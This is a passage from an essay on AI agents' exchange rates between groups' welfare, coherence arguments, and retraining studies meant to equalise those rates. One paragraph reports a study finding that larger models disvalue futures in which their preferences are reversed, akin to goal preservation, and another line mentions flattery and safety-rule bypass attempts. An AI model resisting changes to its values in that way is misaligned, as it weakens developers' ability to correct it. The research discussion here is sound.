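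Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that an advanced system will treat any irrationality in itself as something to improve, and so will become increasingly rational. We can therefore expect this agent to look for a single rate. It could use 1:1 everywhere, 3:1 everywhere, or a rate in between, such as the geometric mean, √(1 × 3) ≈ 1.73. The table shows how it would then score the three policies.

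| Rate used everywhere | Weight of group B | P (10, 0) | Q (6, 6) | R (8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 1.73:1 | 0.58 | 10 | 9.46 | 10.89 |
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 10 | 8 | 9.67 |

All three repairs stop the money pump, but they affect group B differently. The first removes the bias. The second weakens it in decisions about floods but introduces it into decisions about clinics, where the agent used to be fair. The third applies the full bias to every decision and would make the agent choose P, which gives group B nothing.

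The geometric mean treats the two groups' figures alike. The ordinary average of the rates 1 and 3 makes one unit for A worth 2 for B. Averaging B's weights, 1 and ⅓, instead gives ⅔, which makes one unit for A worth only 1.5 for B. The geometric mean gives 1.73 either way. This is a reason to prefer the geometric mean to the ordinary average, but it doesn't show that the agent should average at all.

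The agent's present values rule out some repairs. A rate of 10:1 would also stop the pump, but the agent would regard it as worse than 3:1 in both contexts. On the earlier curve, W<sub>A</sub>² + W<sub>B</sub>² = 100, an agent that used 3:1 would choose about (9.49, 3.16), and one that used 10:1 would choose about (9.95, 1.00). The second outcome scores lower at both the clinic rate (10.95 against 12.65) and the flood rate (10.28 against 10.54). Any rate from 1:1 to 3:1 avoids this objection.

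Within that range, the agent needs something other than coherence to choose a rate. The argument about preserving goals doesn't help, because the agent has no single present weighting to judge the change by. If it considers the problem while planning flood defences, it will see extending 3:1 to clinics as an improvement, but if it is planning clinics, it will want to use 1:1 for floods. It might also keep the rate it uses most often, to disrupt fewer of its plans. An agent could dismiss 3:1 as a mistake if it believed in treating people equally, or 1:1 if it believed in putting group A first.

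### Does an agent need a rate at all?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid sure losses without settling on one rate. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

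Thornley concluded that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent who violates the axioms of expected utility is exposed to avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from the four axioms, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose.

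Completeness is the crucial axiom, since Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three all assume it. An agent violates completeness if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain when one option is slightly improved. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg.

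An agent could have such gaps about how much people count. Suppose it prefers one policy to another only if the first scores higher at every rate from 1:1 to 3:1. It then prefers R to Q, because R scores higher in every row of the table. But it has no preference between P and either Q or R, because P scores lower than both at 1:1 and higher than both at 3:1.

Thornley shows that this agent can protect itself from exploitation by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it holds R, and somebody offers P for R and then Q for P. The agent has no preference against either trade, but making both would leave it with Q, which it likes less than R at every rate in its range. Its preferences don't compel it to make these trades, and if it has already given up R for P, the policy tells it to refuse Q and keep P.

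The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices and has transitive preferences. A conflict could arise only if every remaining option were worse, in the agent's own view, than something it had turned down. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned that option down.

Gustafsson assumes that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options it can still reach, not on those it has passed up. On that assumption, the agent can't cite its earlier refusal of R as a reason to refuse Q. Thornley replies that people who make predictions about AI need to know what advanced agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. A policy that prevents losses and never goes against the agent's preferences seems easy to adopt, whether or not philosophers think it rational to take past options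 into account.

Another objection is that the policy needs foresight where a fixed rate doesn't. Suppose the agent can bring 1 unit to group A or 2 to group B, and is later surprised by a chance to bring 1 unit to A or 1.2 to B. If it has no preference in either case, it might help A first and B second. The result is then (1, 1.2), but the reverse would have given (1, 2). An agent with any fixed rate would avoid this waste without knowing that the second choice was coming, because it would never choose 1.2 units for B over 1 for A after turning down 2 for B. Thornley can reply that the agent's ignorance is to blame for the loss, not its preferences. Even so, the fixed rate has a practical advantage for an agent that often meets surprises.

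The agent may behave as if it had a fixed rate, but that rate depends on the order of the offers. If it gives up R for P and then refuses Q, it makes the same choices as an agent that gives group B a fixed weight between ⅓ and 0.4. If it had started with P, accepted R and then refused Q, it would have looked like an egalitarian. So we may not be able to predict its choices in one sequence of offers from its choices in the previous one.

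I find Thornley's main point persuasive, because an agent that plans ahead can avoid sure losses without choosing a rate. But this does little to help group B. The agent prefers 10 units for A to 9 for B, and it prefers helping B to giving A 10 units only if B would gain more than 30. If B would gain between 10 and 30, the agent has no preference, and it could always choose A without violating its policy.

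### Retraining toward a citizens' assembly

Developers can change a language model's preferences by retraining it, without needing its agreement. Mazeika and colleagues tested how models rate such changes. They took pairs of outcomes from their list of 500, noted which one a model preferred, and measured how much utility the model assigned to a future in which that preference had reversed. Larger models tended to assign less utility to the reversal of strong preferences.

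This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The models only compared descriptions of possible futures. A model's dislike of a reversal of its values can also be a sign that those values are good. For example, a model that prefers a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact should object to a future in which it prefers the impact. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would object to giving two nationalities equal weight.

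In the same study, the researchers retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly brings together randomly selected people to deliberate on public questions. Here, a larger model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data with details such as age, occupation and income. The researchers randomly assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans. Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes was better, and the small model learned to reproduce the vote shares on about 80% of them.

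On the remaining questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before retraining and 90.6% afterwards. Its political preferences also became more balanced. In open-ended questions, it chose the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterwards. By this measure, its choices followed its utilities slightly less closely after retraining, so greater coherence doesn't seem to explain why its values changed.

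The results cover the model's agreement with the assembly and its political preferences, but not its exchange rates between lives, so we can't assume that these became more equal. Every simulated citizen was a US resident, so the procedure resembles the closed impartiality that Sen criticized. If the citizens gave foreigners half weight, a model that learned their preferences perfectly would do the same. Six votes per question is also a small sample, and the votes came from another language model, which may have had unequal exchange rates too.

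### Training for consistency

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how training affected exchange rates between lives. They wanted models to treat matching political subjects alike, for example by criticizing Islam as readily as Christianity, or by praising Obama and Reagan in similar terms. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For half of these, another model compared each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. For the other half, Qwen was rewarded for answering political requests helpfully, so that it couldn't score well just by avoiding the subject.

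The researchers then used the method from *Utility Engineering* to estimate exchange rates between lives, which the training hadn't targeted. Before training, the model valued every non-white racial group's lives well below white lives. Afterwards, all four groups were much closer to equality. On a logarithmic scale, the rates' overall distance from equality fell by between 24% and 67% in each of four categories (race, religion, political orientation and public figures), but didn't reach zero in any of them.

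This is good evidence that training can make a model's exchange rates more equal, though it comes from one fairly small model. The estimates also have the same weaknesses as the original method, so a rate may have moved toward 1 only because the model became more sensitive to the number of lives. The training rewards a midpoint between two examples that a model wrote, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if those examples are lopsided, the trained model will inherit the imbalance.

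The word "consistency" in the study's title means something different from coherence. Phan and colleagues call a model inconsistent if it treats two counterparts differently, much as the half-weight agent does with groups A and B. This is closer to the swap test than to the money pump. The trainers decided which subjects were counterparts and rewarded the model for treating them alike. None of the study's three further evaluations, including the one on exchange rates, tests whether the model's preferences also became less cyclic.

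Training that rewarded only coherence might leave an unequal weighting of persons unchanged. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models ranked improved versions of a statement in the right order, and they suggest that future work could use this test as a reward. They also cite studies in which training for consistency made models less likely to flatter users or to give in to attempts to bypass their safety rules. But neither improvement measures how a model weights persons.

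Suppose a ladder has seven policies that bring group B 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 units of welfare, and an agent compares each with a policy that brings 5.5 units to group A. An agent with equal weights prefers to help B from 6 units upward, and the half-weight agent does so from 12 upward. Neither prefers to help B at one rung but A at a higher rung, so both get a perfect score on the ladder test. A reward based on that test would give the half-weight agent no reason to change.

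For a model whose rates vary, the trainers' choices would matter more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models express in short and long answers. It doesn't retrain them, but it suggests fine-tuning a model to present arguments in a "developer-specified order", or linking the values in its short answers to those in its long ones. If a model used 1:1 in short answers and 3:1 in long ones, training the long answers to match the short ones would remove the bias, while the reverse would spread it to the short ones. A developer could train a separate copy each way and measure both copies' exchange rates afterwards. Both could pass the same coherence test, even if one counted group B's welfare at a third of group A's.
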